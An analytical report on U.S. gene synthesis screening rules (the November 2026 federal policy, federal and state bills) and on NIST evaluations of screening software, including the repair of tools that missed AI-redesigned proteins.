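The researcher picks a supplier from the HHS list. The supplier verifies who she is and passes the sequence to a verified screener, which flags it and reports the flag to the federal authorities. The supplier asks her for much the same evidence as before. If the evidence satisfies the supplier, it ships the gene and keeps the record until at least November 2035. If not, it reports its concern. If she had bought from a cheaper company that wasn't on the list, she would have risked her grant and possibly her university's funding.

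Under the policy, a diagnostics start-up with only private investors could buy the same gene from any supplier. A large supplier would most likely run a similar check, because keeping separate systems for two kinds of customer is a nuisance and IGSC members have promised to screen every gene order. A supplier that serves only private customers might not check the order at all, and neither it nor the start-up would be violating the policy. If the start-up accepted a federal life sciences grant, the policy would cover it as a recipient, like the university.

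Finally, suppose the biologist makes the gene on a benchtop synthesizer that her laboratory bought in 2024. No DNA supplier is involved, and the rule requiring synthesizers to block unauthorised jobs doesn't apply to a machine of that age. Any check would have to come from her university or from safeguards the manufacturer had already built in. A machine bought under the new policy would not run the job until a verified screener had authorised it.

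### How biosecurity experts received it

Phie Jacobs covered the policy for *Science*. The article's introductory summary, as reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, describes the experts' reaction as "tempered praise". Endy thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT was also glad that the government had finally begun to act, and he expected the policy to make misuse harder.

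Esvelt complained that some of the policy's key wording remains vague. He objected in particular that a threshold based on length leaves the shortest orders unscreened. The specialists whom Cerles and colleagues consulted considered 50 a practical limit, which may explain the number but doesn't resolve his objection.

He also regretted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers, and hoped it would push companies to screen everyone. The White House evidently hopes so too, since it asks for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI quotes this line and dismisses it as an unsupported aspiration.

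Both may be right, about different companies. A supplier with many university customers must pay for verified screening anyway, and checking the rest of its orders costs relatively little more. A supplier with only private customers would bear the whole cost for no return, and these suppliers most need an incentive to screen. The White House concedes in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. NTI favors legislation covering every supplier, as do several large American synthesis companies.

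Gronvall pointed out that the policy has force only inside the United States, while most customers for synthetic DNA are elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins had offered a partial answer before the policy appeared, suggesting that access to the American market may spread screening abroad more effectively than diplomacy does. The 2024 framework gave foreign companies the same incentive, but a signature is no longer enough to qualify.

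Gronvall considers screening necessary but sees it as one tool among many. She would like more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that help in any pandemic, whether it starts in nature or in a laboratory. The policy doesn't address these spending priorities, though perhaps a policy on DNA orders can't be expected to.

Esvelt also expects a huge amount of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. The public list should spare them from assessing suppliers, but they will still have to help document flagged orders that are legitimate.

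NTI worries most about how long the policy will last. It is an executive policy, so a later administration can revise it without Congress, as the current one did when it replaced the 2024 framework. If the new policy takes full effect on schedule, it will do so about 15 months before the next presidential inauguration. The White House called for a review at least every four years. That is faster than the 13 years HHS took to revise its 2010 guidance, but slow compared with the progress of AI models that design biological sequences, so whether screening keeps up will depend largely on how often NIST updates its list between reviews.

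### The year before the rules apply

The government had published the policy by the end of November 2026, but the systems needed to carry it out did not yet seem to exist. On 30 November, CITI Program still described NIST's standards, the verification of screeners and the public list of suppliers as forthcoming. It suggested that institutions begin working out how the requirements would affect them before the purchasing deadlines arrived. A university could start identifying where its laboratories buy DNA, but it had no public list to check those suppliers against.

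The rules for the interim are unclear. CITI Program writes that the policy replaces the 2024 framework and will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 HHS guidance once fully implemented. The framework therefore no longer applies, but the voluntary guidance stays in place until about October 2027. Some grants presumably still contain the old condition, which refers to a framework the White House has withdrawn, and it is not known whether an agency would enforce it. Grantees are probably safest if they keep buying from companies that signed the old attestation, because those companies are also the most likely to appear on the new list.

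## Bills to cover every DNA provider in the United States

The November policy leaves out buyers without federal money, and their share of the market is uncertain. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate of 25%, the closest available figure, but it describes human pathogen research, which may not closely match DNA orders. The estimate also omits buyers who do no recognised research, who are largely the people screening is meant to catch.

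The White House can't close this gap by itself. A university that accepts a federal grant agrees to the government's terms, but those terms don't bind a company that takes no federal money. A federal agency can impose duties on that company only if Congress has given it the power by law. Mehta and Hopkins also recommend putting screening conditions in federal procurement contracts, which would cover more companies but not those with only private customers. After the policy came out, NTI argued that Congress could cover the rest, and that the text for such a law already existed.

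### What the Cotton-Klobuchar bill would require

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would cover anyone who makes synthetic nucleic acids and sells them to people in the United States, along with anyone who makes, distributes or resells synthesis machines there. It would apply regardless of a company's size or source of funding, and foreign companies selling to buyers in the United States would have the same duties as domestic ones. It would not cover a drug company that makes DNA only for its own research.

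The Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to write the regulations. HHS wrote the voluntary guidance of 2010 and 2023, but the bill would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses the technical experts at NIST. NIST would develop the standards, test screening methods and build prototype models that predict what a sequence does.

Every covered provider would have to screen orders against a list of sequences of concern that the Secretary draws up, and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. It would also have to be able to submit information about worrying orders, in a form that protects customers' privacy, to a shared system that could connect related orders at different companies, which no single provider can do alone. The Secretary could run the system or hand it to an independent organisation.

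Cotton and Klobuchar left most of the technical choices to the Commerce Department. Their bill sets no minimum length for the orders a provider must screen and doesn't define a sequence of concern. Unlike the November policy, it doesn't set a record-keeping period or require providers to report suspicious customers to the FBI. Commerce could presumably add some of this by regulation, but a company might argue in court that Congress hadn't authorised it.

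To enforce the bill's requirements, Commerce would set up audits to check whether companies had properly scrutinised orders and customers, and would red-team them at random intervals. A provider that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem and could lose its certification if it didn't. The bill doesn't specify the length of the grace period. The Attorney General could then sue, and a court could order the provider to stop the violation or to pay up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for a company, with both limits rising with inflation.

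A $750,000 penalty is not much of a deterrent to a large manufacturer, and the bill doesn't make clear whether that cap applies to each bad order or to the whole course of conduct. The court order is probably the stronger deterrent. The enforcement clause also needs correcting because it refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.

These penalties fall on the seller, while those in the November policy fall mainly on the buyer. But the bill would also require anyone who receives federal funds, for life sciences or anything else, to buy only from compliant providers. This rule is useful even though every provider has to comply, because an American court would struggle to collect damages from a small company overseas, and it is much easier to hold that company's American customers to a purchasing rule.

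Commerce would have to review its regulations at least every two years, twice as often as the White House has promised to review its own policy. The regulations would replace only voluntary earlier federal guidelines on screening, including the 2023 HHS guidance. The bill predates the November policy and does not address it. Since a grant condition is arguably not voluntary, both the regulations and that policy could apply until someone reconciled them.

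The last two sections go beyond DNA orders. One tells NIST to create a "sandbox", a protected setting for testing biosecurity tools and forms of oversight. The other gives OSTP 90 days to assess how the government supervises biological risks and to plan more coherent oversight. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, praise this part in particular, because the United States still has no clear, accountable oversight of biological risks. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until there is a full strategy.

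The sponsors give somewhat different reasons for the bill. In the announcement from Senator Tom Cotton's office, Cotton emphasises innovation and the protection of American breakthroughs in medicine and agriculture, while Klobuchar wants companies to know who their customers are and what they will do with the material. The bill's opening findings follow Cotton's order of priorities, starting with the danger of losing biotechnology leadership to foreign adversaries and mentioning new pathogens near the end.

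### The other federal bills

The House received its own bill on 31 August 2026. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), it aims to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", a phrase that refers to the constitutional power Congress uses to regulate private business. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles much business and health regulation. The timing was poor because the Congress had only four months left, with an election in between.

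Mandatory screening had been before Congress for three years by then. The first bill to propose it was the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023, from Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, according to a briefing from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The group supports the Cotton-Klobuchar bill as the successor to that bill. A pandemic preparedness draft from the U.S. Senate (2023) would only have given HHS a year to update its voluntary guidance, and HHS updated the guidance that October without the legislation. BillTrack50 records that in September 2024 a House committee approved a bill that would have authorised $5 million a year for NIST to work on screening standards. The bill went no further in that Congress.

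Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, brought the idea back in April 2025 as the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (H.R. 3029). Under the bill, NIST would convene companies, academics and non-profit groups to agree on voluntary best practices. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents the voluntary approach as an advantage, saying the bill strengthens biosecurity "without regulation".

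### California's law and New York's bill

California legislators have been trying to regulate DNA providers since 2020. Their first bill, AB 70, would have required a provider either to join the IGSC or to have the state's Department of Public Health verify that its screening was at least as good (BillTrack50, *CA AB70*). The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in October 2021. A less demanding bill, AB 1963, became law in 2022. It required the California State University to write purchasing guidance and asked the University of California to do the same, according to the University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products*.

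The third attempt, Assemblymember Marc Berman's AB 1864, passed its final Assembly vote 77 to 0 on 20 August 2026, and the governor signed it on 30 September. It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), forbids providers to make synthetic nucleic acids in California, or to sell or deliver them to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 OSTP framework and post a public attestation. The same rule applies to makers of benchtop synthesizers. The framework mostly described what providers "should" do, and California makes those steps mandatory. Steps that the framework only "encouraged" remain optional. A violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. At the maximum rate, a company would pass the federal bill's $750,000 after 150 days.

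From January, a DNA supplier will have a legal duty to screen orders from a privately funded start-up in San Diego. It will have the same duty for a similar start-up in Boston only if it makes the DNA in California.

Berman's law is tied to the September 2024 version of the federal framework, and no later federal version can replace it unless California legislators amend the law. The White House withdrew that framework 36 days after the governor signed the law, but California is still about to enforce it.

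A fixed text protects the state if a future president weakens the rules, and it avoids the constitutional problems that can arise when a state lets a federal agency rewrite its law. But it also means that California has adopted the framework's unfinished parts. The law delays the framework's second stage by a year, to 13 October 2027, when providers will have to make efforts to screen sequences by function. OSTP promised guidance on which sequences count but had still not published it as of early October 2026. California might use NIST's new list in practice, but the law does not provide for this.

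California's law also keeps self-attestation, with no audits or test orders. A false statement now carries a penalty, which it didn't under the OSTP framework, but the Attorney General would first have to discover that it was false. The law's checks on compliance are therefore weaker than those in both the November policy and the Cotton-Klobuchar bill.

California's rule may be stronger than the November policy on older benchtop machines. It may preserve OSTP's limit on reagent sales, which the November policy seems to lack. That depends on whether a court accepts that following the framework "with respect to" the equipment includes following a rule about reagents.

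The New York State Assembly's *Bioterrorism prevention act* (2025), numbered A3283, is simpler and barely a page long. It would have required providers and equipment makers to follow whatever regulations the state health department, taking account of the IGSC's protocol, issued on dangerous sequences, customers and records. The department could have updated the rules without going back to the legislature, but the bill gave companies little idea of what they would have to do.

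The New York Assembly passed its gene synthesis bill on 23 March 2026. The last step recorded in PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* is the bill's referral to the Senate's health committee that day. A matching Senate bill reached the floor calendar, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9279A* (2026). The legislature adjourned on 5 June, apparently without a Senate vote on either bill. Supporters would have to start again in 2027 and find a new Senate sponsor, because Michael Gianaris, who introduced the Senate bill, is leaving the legislature, according to NYSAFP's *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026).

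| | S. 3741 (federal) | AB 1864 (California) | A3283 (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone selling DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to US buyers | Anyone making them in California or selling to customers there | Providers and makers of their equipment |
| Source of the rules | New Commerce Department regulations | The 2024 OSTP framework, fixed as of September 2024 | New state health department regulations |
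| Outside checks | Audits and random red-team tests | None | Left to the department |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for individuals, $750,000 for companies | $5,000 a day | None in the bill |
| Outcome | In committee at last record | Signed 30 September 2026 | Passed the Assembly only |

### Why providers ask for regulation

Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that synthetic DNA providers are asking the government to regulate them, which companies do not usually do. His argument is mainly about competition. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. A company that doesn't screen can take that customer, and it faces no penalty under voluntary rules. He thinks some company will eventually put the money ahead of screening.

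Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist Bioscience, says in the Americans for Responsible Innovation briefing that the vast majority of companies are good actors but that some are not. The briefing also cites recent red-team studies in which several American companies shipped pathogen fragments without asking the buyer anything. If one of those fragments contributed to an outbreak, the public probably wouldn't distinguish between careful and careless companies, and the rules that followed might be much harsher than those now proposed.

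The providers' support for a mandate is self-interested, but that doesn't make it wrong. A company that already screens every order loses little under a mandate and benefits considerably if its cheaper rivals have to screen too. The providers' support is therefore decent evidence that the rules are workable for companies like them, but much weaker evidence that they are workable for a firm with ten employees. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill also omits something providers might want, since it gives them no protection from liability.

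Gammack also thinks compulsory screening won't be enough, and wants better technology for catching AI-designed sequences as well. A law requiring every company to run today's software would not make those sequences easier to catch.

### Cost, incumbents and rules that age

Small providers have the most obvious reason to object. Screening costs an estimated $15 an order, which hardly matters on a large gene but would nearly double the price of a $20 fragment. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that the benefits are worth it, citing a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. They expect a broadly similar result in the United States.

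That ratio is less certain than it looks because it depends on guesses about how likely a catastrophe is and how much screening reduces the chance. It also doesn't address the burden on small providers, which pay the £1 while the public gets the £3.50 in benefits. Free screening software helps more with that, and the bill would also ease the burden. The government would help with ambiguous results, established universities could get faster review, and clearly harmless products could skip customer screening. The bill doesn't exempt small firms, and an exemption would be hard to justify because they are the least likely to screen.

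Incumbents could also use regulation to keep newcomers out. Big providers have the staff to sit on advisory panels and could push for requirements that only they can afford. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards work against this. They are probably right if the standard measures results, because a newcomer with cheap software that catches the right sequences would pass the same test as everyone else. Much also depends on who writes the test. California's vetoed 2021 bill would have let companies qualify by joining the IGSC, which came close to letting incumbents certify their competitors. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill is safer because Commerce would control the list and the audits and would only consult the industry.

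Gammack credits California for acting but worries that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around. Berman's law used federal definitions, which was a fairly good way to avoid a patchwork until the federal government changed them. A company can probably comply with both Berman's law and the federal rules by following whichever is stricter on each point and posting the attestation, but this would get tedious with five or ten states involved.

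The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would displace voluntary federal guidelines but has no clause overriding state law, so California's rules would survive unless a court found that they conflicted with the new regulations. Congress would have to add such a clause to set a single national standard, and California might object to losing rules it already has.

Mehta and Hopkins identify keeping rules adaptable as one of the field's main difficulties. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill handles this reasonably well. It provides for two-year reviews and a fast procedure for provisionally adding sequences to the list, possibly with the help of software that scans new research papers. California's law shows the risk of rules that don't adapt, since parts of it were out of date before it took effect.

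### Where the bills stand as the Congress ends

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then dies. The last recorded action on the Cotton-Klobuchar bill was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. According to the latest record, H.R. 10197 was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless leaders attach one of them to a larger bill in the final weeks, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

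This is a disappointing result given the "genuine bipartisan momentum" that Franz (2026) describes in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The momentum seems real enough, since a Republican and a Democrat are leading the Senate bill and providers are asking for regulation. But hardly anyone outside the field is demanding a law on DNA orders, and Congress can easily wait another year to pass a bill that most people mildly favour. The November policy may also have reduced some of the pressure to legislate, since senators can now say that the government has dealt with the problem.

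The Salinas-McCormick bill, which requires nothing of providers, got furthest in Congress. The House passed it in July 2026, and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee presented it as a gain for both security and competitiveness in *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. On 21 July it reached the Senate Commerce Committee, which already had the Cotton-Klobuchar bill.

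It could still be useful because it would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50, and the November policy depends on NIST work that has no secure funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would give NIST more to do without authorising any money.

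## Tests of whether screening software works

The November policy, the Cotton-Klobuchar bill and California's law all rely on screening software to recognise dangerous sequences in orders. For years a company had no good way to check whether its software could do this. Beal (2024), a developer of screening software, asked how a firm that had just installed some would even know whether it worked. His group of four software developers and two DNA companies started by finding out which sequences their programs agreed were dangerous. The comparison was awkward because each program reported its results differently.

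### How to measure detection

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous sequences that the software flags. If a test contains 200 dangerous sequences and the software flags 190 of them, its sensitivity is 95%. Specificity is the share of harmless sequences that the software lets through. A specificity of 99% means that the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless sequences, which is its false alarm rate.

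Neither number means much alone. Software that flagged every order would have perfect sensitivity, and software that flagged nothing would have perfect specificity.

Test results often also include accuracy, the share of all sequences, dangerous and harmless, that the software labels correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on what share of the sequences is dangerous. If ten sequences in 100,000 are dangerous, software that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

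### NIST's blinded comparison

The best public evidence on the main screening tools comes from NIST. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on 999 DNA fragments, each 200 nucleotides long. The 499 dangerous fragments came from disease-related genes of regulated bacteria and viruses, and NIST had checked that each appeared only in regulated organisms within its own database of complete genomes. The 500 harmless fragments came from five bacteria and from five viruses that infect only bacteria.

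NIST shuffled the fragments, removed their labels and sent them to the developers of Aclid, the Common Mechanism, FAST-NA Scanner and UltraSEQ. It ran SeqScreen and SecureDNA itself.

Every tool had a sensitivity above 95% and an accuracy above 97%. The most sensitive tools each missed one of the 499 dangerous fragments, and the least sensitive missed 24. False alarm rates ranged from zero to 3.3%, and the tool with no false alarms missed 17 dangerous fragments. All six tools matched NIST's labels on 923 fragments, and no more than two differed from NIST on any of the others, so a majority vote would have labelled every fragment correctly.

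Most of the disagreements were about definitions. Some fragments had a DNA sequence found only in a regulated organism but coded for a stretch of protein that unregulated relatives also have. HHS's exemption for shared sequences doesn't specify whether to compare DNA or protein, and the tools handled this differently.

The screening tools also differed on which genes contribute to disease. Scientists may list a gene as a virulence factor because a microbe becomes less harmful without it, even if harmless bacteria need the same gene for ordinary metabolism. One tool let such a gene through as "housekeeping", a category that no official guidance has defined.

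Differences between databases caused other disagreements. NIST had compared its fragments only with complete genomes, while some tools also used partial genomes and found matches to organisms that are not on any regulatory list. An organism's name, which determines whether the lists cover it, can also be disputed.

About half of the false alarms came from a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has regulated relatives. An older version of one tool produced many more false alarms than the current one. Its developers made its results consistent with the other tools' after comparing databases with competitors, so at least some disagreements between tools are fairly easy to fix.

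The comparison was a baseline test, and an easy one in some respects. NIST chose sequences it considered clear cases, and the fragments were four times as long as the November policy's threshold. NIST is now preparing a 50-nucleotide version. All the sequences came from nature, so the results don't show how well the tools handle AI-designed sequences. The tools' developers co-wrote the paper, although the blinding limited their ability to influence the scores.

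### Agreeing on what counts as a sequence of concern

NIST had to decide which fragments were dangerous before it could score the tools. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a much larger project that grew out of an IGSC working group, has tried to settle that question for the whole industry. It brings together DNA companies, software developers, policymakers and scientists. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) report its first results in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*.

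The consortium collected about 1.1 million sequences from export-controlled pathogens and toxins, unregulated relatives of those pathogens, organisms that biologists commonly study, and a public registry of engineered DNA parts. The screening systems Aclid, UltraSEQ, the Common Mechanism and FAST-NA Scanner then assessed every sequence. The consortium combined their results into four categories.

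| Category | What the four systems did |
|---|---|
| Flag | At least one flagged the sequence and none cleared it |
| No flag | At least two cleared it and none flagged it |
| Optional flag | None flagged it and at most one cleared it |
| Disputed | At least one flagged it and at least one cleared it |

The systems agreed on "flag" or "no flag" for 80.5% of the sequences and disagreed on 4.4%. The remaining 15% or so fell under "optional flag", mostly because scientists know too little about what those genes do.

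The 80.5% figure slightly overstates agreement, because a sequence counts as an agreed flag even if only one system flags it and the other three are undecided. The harmless relatives also raise the average, since the systems cleared nearly all of them. For sequences from the controlled pathogens and toxins, agreement was 52.8%. Most genes in even a very dangerous bacterium have little to do with what makes it dangerous, so this lower figure is less alarming than it sounds.

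Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that four systems can agree and still be wrong. The consortium therefore wrote a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether a sequence should be flagged. Any member could propose a rule supported by published science, and the members then discussed it until no serious technical objection remained. Over 11 months, they made 23 proposals and included 17 in version 1.0, which was released within the consortium in September 2025. One accepted rule exempts the genes for ribosomal RNA, which every cell uses to make proteins, from flagging. Members then searched the collection for ribosomal genes that the systems had put in another category and corrected their categories.

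The first version covers viruses that could cause a human pandemic, controlled toxins and several classes of low-risk genes. Applying it reduced the number of disputed sequences from controlled viruses by 44.3%, but the number across the whole collection by only 10.7%. The developers of the participating systems have updated their software to match.

Version 1.0 of the rubric has few rules for bacteria and none specifically for fungi, and it labels any sequence outside its rules "undefined". The consortium's plans for 2026 included work on bacterial and fungal pathogens, dangerous organisms that are not on any regulatory list, criteria based on what a sequence does, and cases in which countries regulate the same sequence differently.

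The companies that will have to meet the standard are helping to write it. That's a reasonable way to get a usable standard, but they have an interest in keeping the number of flags down. Outsiders can't easily check the result because, for security reasons, the consortium licenses its test collection only to qualified organisations. NIST, which the November policy put in charge of the official list, could provide some independence by reviewing the rubric before adopting any of it.

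### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 orders. Ten contain a dangerous sequence and come from customers who shouldn't have it, and the other 99,990 are harmless. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, both within the range that NIST found.

The software flags 9.5 of the ten dangerous orders on average, so it misses about one dangerous order in every 200,000 orders screened. It also flags 1% of the harmless orders, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. Staff must review about 1,010 flags, and fewer than 1% of them are for dangerous orders.

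Suppose also that each review takes a specialist half an hour and costs the company $40. In the table, the sensitivity stays at 95% and the false alarm rate varies.

| False alarm rate | Flags to review | Flags for each real one | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (among the lowest in NIST's comparison) | 210 | 22 | 105 | $8,400 |
| 1% | 1,010 | 106 | 505 | $40,400 |
| 3.3% (the highest in NIST's comparison) | 3,310 | 348 | 1,655 | $132,400 |
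| 45% (the most that NIST's pass marks allow at this sensitivity) | 45,000 | 4,700 | 22,500 | $1.8 million |

The last row follows from the pass marks of 95% sensitivity and 75% accuracy that NIST chose after its comparison. NIST's test has equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Software with 95% sensitivity can therefore pass with only 55% specificity. NIST set the accuracy mark low because it considers a missed sequence worse than a false alarm. But no provider could operate with software that flags 45% of harmless sequences, and Laird and colleagues themselves warn that too many false alarms tire reviewers and may cause them to miss a real threat. Every tool in the comparison exceeded 97% accuracy, so NIST could raise the mark considerably without failing any of them.

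A small provider with 5,000 orders a year would have about 50 flags at the 1% rate, or one a week. At $40 each, reviewing them would cost $2,000 a year, or 40 cents per order. Staffing is the harder problem, because one flag a week doesn't justify a specialist's salary. The provider could pay an outside firm to review the flagged orders or let an unqualified employee approve them.

The cost is also more noticeable on a single order. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide that Sentinel Bio staff wrote for the Institute for Progress, a typical gene costs $70 to $210. A $40 review would cost more than half as much as a $70 gene, and the customer would have to wait for the review.

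IFP cites a study in which checking each customer's background cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with AI assistance, at the same or better accuracy. Those figures don't include a specialist's time to interpret a match, but they suggest that background checks could soon become much cheaper.

The example omits the many flags raised when scientists order a real sequence of concern for good reasons. Laird and colleagues put the share of flagged sequences in most companies' orders at under 5%, which could still mean several thousand flags in 100,000 orders. Better software can't remove flags on legitimate orders, because the sequence has been identified correctly and only a check on the customer can resolve the case. NIST also measured its rates on short fragments. The rate for whole orders may be higher, because a gene of 1,500 nucleotides gives the software more chances to raise a false alarm.

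### Resemblance and function

Screening by resemblance compares an order with known sequences and flags it if the match is close enough. Screening by function predicts what the ordered DNA, or the protein it codes for, would do. Functional screening could in principle recognise a harmful protein with an unfamiliar sequence, and it could also clear a harmless gene that comes from a dangerous organism.

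Policy documents also use "function" in another sense, to decide which sequences belong on the screening list. The 2024 framework changed what belongs on that list by telling providers to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease. Once the list is written, ordinary software can find sequences that resemble its entries. *ADAPT* (Palya and Nelson, 2026) treats the list and the software as separate gaps and argues that neither the United States nor anyone else has closed them.

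In practice, the two methods overlap. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that several tools already do more than look for similarity to a known pathogen, and some predict what shorter sequences do. But Palya and Nelson don't think any current tool can reliably detect a threat by its function alone.

Much of today's software draws partly on FunGCAT, a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded from 2017 to 2022. The programme produced three screening tools, including early versions of FAST-NA and SeqScreen. It also improved the scientific record of what many viral genes do and helped make 50-nucleotide screening practical.

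Palya and Nelson propose a five-year successor costing $65 million to $80 million. Researchers would spend the first two years defining sequences of concern by several properties, such as what a sequence does, whether a pathogen needs it to cause disease and how strong the evidence is. They would then build and test software based on that definition. The software would run fast checks on every order and use slower AI models only for orders those checks couldn't resolve, which should keep costs and false alarms down.

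The AI models are protein language models, which learn patterns from very large numbers of protein sequences. They can sometimes group proteins with similar functions even when the sequences differ, and they have learned to recognise a new type of toxin from a few dozen examples. But function prediction works markedly worse for rare functions than for common ones, and most harmful functions are rare. The models would need new laboratory data, and a model good at recognising harmful proteins would itself need protection from misuse. Palya and Nelson also concede that their programme could not directly detect a protein that causes harm in a way nobody has seen before.

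IFP argues that governments should get more companies screening before they spend heavily on AI-designed threats, because better software is no help at a company that doesn't screen. The argument carries some weight because the people making it work at Sentinel Bio, which funds a company developing function-based screening. Palya and Nelson reply in effect that building the definitions and data now will cost less than repairing the system after a failure. The proposals compete less than they seem to, since passing a law and running a research programme need different people. A five-year programme that began in 2027 would not finish until 2032, which is a good reason to start it before every company is screening.

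### The October 2025 finding and the repairs

In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some proteins of concern after AI tools redesigned them.

The researchers published the weakness and the repairs together. Their co-authors included screening software developers and employees of DNA manufacturers, so those who could fix the problem knew about it before the public did. Computer security researchers also often wait to publish a flaw until the developer has had time to fix it.

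Palya and Nelson report that three of the tools flagged 97% to 99% of the most plausible redesigns after developers modified the tools. "Plausible" here refers to computer predictions about the proteins, which can be wrong. NIST worked with Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience to redesign safe proteins and test the results in the laboratory. The redesigns had predicted structures similar to the originals, but they didn't necessarily still work. The danger was therefore probably smaller than the number of missed redesigns suggests, though nobody can say how much smaller without testing the dangerous proteins themselves.

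NIST has since worked with Harvard Medical School and the Align Foundation to measure the activity of more than 30,000 AI-generated enzyme variants, and found that performance varied between AI models. In a further project, NIST and its partners tested about 40,000 variants in just over two months. Tests on that scale, still with safe proteins, could show whether AI design is becoming reliable enough to make it more serious when screening misses a sequence.

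Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four recently repaired tools a harder test, using short pieces of redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after their developers upgraded them. The test was more demanding than anything the United States had asked for in its 2024 framework.

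These results are encouraging about the tools but less so about the method, because developers had to repair their software for one kind of redesign and then, in two cases, upgrade it again for a harder version of the same problem. Wittmann and colleagues warned that the repairs might not hold as AI models improve, and Horvitz still considers new approaches to screening urgent. A repair also protects only the companies that install it, so a provider running an old version in 2027 would still have the weakness fixed in 2025.

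### From good software to good screening

Two companies can run the same software with different settings and get different results. NIST has therefore offered a monthly test for providers since August 2025, through IBBIS, SecureDNA and the research organisation MITRE. Each provider receives 1,000 unlabelled sequences and marks each one "flag" or "no flag". The score is based on 400 of them, half dangerous and half harmless. NIST includes the other 600 to hide which sequences it is grading and to try out new ones.

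As of July 2026, providers had a median sensitivity of 96.75% and a median accuracy of 97.88%, both high enough to pass. A provider can miss nine of the 200 dangerous sequences and still pass. The results partly address EBRC's complaint that providers couldn't measure their own performance, but NIST hasn't published how many failed. Providers also choose whether to take part, so the ones with the worst screening are probably missing.

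The monthly test covers only the software, not how staff respond to a flag. Test purchases are a better check on the whole process, and IFP reports that several studies using them found some providers' screening inadequate. Those results are difficult to weigh because researchers disputed the methods of the one public study and the others remain unpublished, partly to avoid exposing particular weaknesses. IFP's writers worked on one of the unpublished studies and have seen evidence from two more, but readers can't check that evidence themselves.

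A provider that ships a test order without asking questions hasn't necessarily failed. NIST regularly buys harmless pieces of viral DNA for its work on diagnostic tests, and it points out that a provider may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. A fair test therefore needs a buyer whom the company has reason to question, along with access to the company's records to see why it approved the order. The red-team tests in the November policy could provide both if NIST has the money to run them.

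### The targets for 2030

Sentinel Bio's numerical targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of companies to screen and for 90% of providers to detect sequences of concern in realistic tests. IFP's field guide traces the 80% figure to a model developed with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist. The model follows a person who tries to buy dangerous DNA and may be deterred, refused or reported at each stage. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of companies made almost no difference in the model, but the benefit grew quickly once coverage passed 50–60%. The field guide describes 80% as a target rather than a threshold, since 75% would be nearly as good.

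They also draw on the history of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. This supports the idea that uncertainty deters people, but it fits badly with the model, in which coverage of 10% or 20% achieves very little. A professional thief steals many cars and will probably take one with a transmitter sooner or later, while someone who wants a particular piece of DNA may need only one successful order. The model seems the better guide, though its conclusions depend on estimates of how such a person would behave, which are based on little data.

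Together, the targets are less strict than they look separately. A company that doesn't screen can't detect anything, so the 90% target must apply only to companies that do. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that sell gene-length DNA. If 160 of them screened and 90% of those screened effectively, 144 would have effective screening and 56 would not. The targets also count companies rather than orders, so a firm with a handful of customers counts as much as one with thousands. They don't specify how many sequences a provider must catch to pass.

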